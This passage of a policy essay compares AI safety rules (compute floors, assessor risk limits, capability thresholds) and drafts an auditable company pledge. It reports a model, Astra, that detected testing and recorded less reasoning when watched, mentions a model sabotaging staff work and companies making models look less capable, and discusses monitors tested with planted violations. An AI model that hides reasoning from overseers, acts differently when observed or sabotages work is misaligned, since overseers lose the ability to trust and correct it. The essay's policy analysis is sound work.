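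An AI company that has to quadruple its safety share quickly would be similarly tempted to waste compute, by rerunning old tests or using its largest model where a small one would do. The AI Futures Project's publication rule would expose this waste but wouldn't forbid it. A low floor that rises slowly would reduce the temptation by giving the company time to hire people who can use the compute well.

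### Can anyone measure the result in time?

Required results also have a serious weakness, because they protect people only if someone can tell, before the harm occurs, that a model has failed. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to this account, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

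The testers concluded that the evidence didn't support a claim of safety, so this doesn't prove that results can't be measured in time. Under a strict safety-case rule, the company has to prove that its system is safe, so an inconclusive result means no release. OpenAI's process allowed the release, and a better test might not have changed that.

Holding companies to a required result is harder for catastrophic risk. The AI Futures Project suggests that independent assessors estimate each company's risk in advance, and gives the example of an average limit of roughly 1 percent a month. Three companies at that limit would together have a 40 percent chance of causing an AI takeover within 17 months. The group calls the limit enormously high and compares it with the American aviation standard of a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

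Even this limit would depend on personal judgment. Suppose three assessors with equal weight put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.8 and 2.6 percent. The average would be 1.2 percent, so the company would have to stop. Without the third assessor, the average would be 0.5 percent and the company could continue. Companies would push hard for lenient assessors, and a hostile government could use strict ones to punish a company it disliked. A compute floor is harder to abuse this way because it is the same for everyone and records can show whether a company met it.

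A limit on current risk also gives companies little reason to pay for research that may take years to help. The AI Futures Project lists this as a limitation of its own proposal, and it is the best remaining argument for a floor. But a floor set at a constant share slows capability research mainly in its early stages, when the group thinks extra time is worth least. A risk limit can also require something more specific than slowing down, such as withdrawing a model that staff have caught sabotaging their work.

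### Does competition starve safety?

80,000 Hours argues that no company wants to slow down first, because each week of delay gives its rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's rules reflect this pressure. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a system with "High" capability to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release. But according to 80,000 Hours, the same update allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

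The risk that careful companies could fall behind is a good argument for binding all competitors, but it doesn't favour a spending floor over a required result. OpenAI now asks for common standards to avoid that risk. Its latest proposal, described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability.

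OpenAI does not say how anyone would enforce this. It wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Competitors could probably agree on how to count chips sooner than on how to measure capability, which gives spending floors an advantage as a first common rule.

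### Mixed designs

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a rule that would take effect only if automated AI research passed a risk threshold. Companies would then have an incentive to move compute and staff from the riskiest work either to research that makes automation safer or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. In a follow-up, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that any intervention should cost little if the danger never appears and shouldn't put careful companies at a disadvantage. They aren't certain that the benefits of deliberate slowing would outweigh the downsides.

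| Design | When it applies | What companies do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project's compute floors | At a low level first, then higher | Publish safety research using 5 percent of compute, later perhaps 25, and meet a minimum for customers | Companies can waste the compute |
| AI Futures Project's risk limit | Once assessors have enough access | Keep estimated risk below a monthly limit | The estimates are judgments |
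| Institute for Progress's conditional shift | After automated research passes a risk threshold | Move resources to safety or to wider use of existing AI | A company could choose wider use and add no safety research |
| OpenAI's capability levels | Before a model passes each level | Demonstrate adequate safeguards | No enforcement or reliable shared measure yet |

A rule that requires safety spending only after a company reaches a capability threshold costs little if the threshold is never reached, but it may fund research too late. In Gan's model, safety research helps far more when it comes early. A company just below the threshold also has a reason to make its models look less capable. The best combination is probably a small permanent spending floor for published research and required results for every important release.

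### A pledge that someone could check

The pledge below combines the two. Its figures suit an invented company about as large as Anthropic in 2026.

| Part | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Total | All compute that we own or rent for research, training and internal work, including idle chips, with chip-hours weighted by speed. |
| Amount and period | At least 10 percent of that total in every quarter of 2027 and 2028, and never less than our audited share for the last quarter of 2026. |
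| Qualifying work | Research to find, understand or reduce dangerous behaviour in AI systems, if we publish the results within six months. Dual-purpose work, product safety training and the monitoring of customers don't count. We will report each of them separately. |
| Result before release | Before staff or customers use a new frontier model, the auditor must agree that the evidence supports our safety case. Our monitors must catch at least 170 of 200 violations that the auditor plants. |
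| Result in use | The rate of serious failures in 2028 will be lower than in 2027 by more than chance can explain. The auditor will choose 120,000 sessions at random each year, apply the same definition and adjust for changes in the mix of tasks. |
| Auditor | A named organisation, with fees paid in advance and access to chip logs, job labels, staff and unreleased models. It will publish its conclusions within 60 days of the end of each quarter. |
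| Consequence | If we miss the compute floor, we will pay twice the cost of the missing compute to a named independent research fund within 90 days. If a model misses its required result, we won't release it, whatever our competitors do. If failures in use don't fall, we will pay for an outside investigation and publish it. |

The 10 percent floor is a judgment. It is within the 5 to 20 percent that the AI Futures Project suggests for a trial, although that range refers to all compute. Idle chips count toward the total so that a pause can't raise the share, and the 2026 baseline stops a company that already spends more from cutting back to 10 percent.

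At a company that uses $3 billion of research compute per quarter, a 10 percent floor is worth $300 million. If the company delivered only 8 percent, it would owe the fund $120 million, twice its $60 million shortfall. The payment has to be larger than the shortfall, or the company could treat it as an ordinary fee for keeping the chips. The company should sign the pledge as a contract with the fund, so that the fund could sue for the money.

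Catching 170 of 200 planted violations would suggest a true detection rate of at least about 79 percent for violations of that kind. The yearly sample is sized for a rate of 40 serious failures per 100,000 sessions, which would mean about 48 failures in 2027. If the company halved that rate, there would be about 24 in 2028, and the audit would have an 80 percent chance of confirming the improvement. Missing the target leads to an investigation rather than a fine because a company that had halved its failure rate could still miss it one time in five. To detect a fall of only a quarter as reliably, the auditor would need about 550,000 sessions a year.

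The pledge does least to ensure that the research is good. A company could meet the floor by publishing many experiments of little value. Outside researchers could grade a random sample of the published work each year, where possible without knowing which company produced it. If the grades are poor, the company should improve the work before anyone asks it to spend more.
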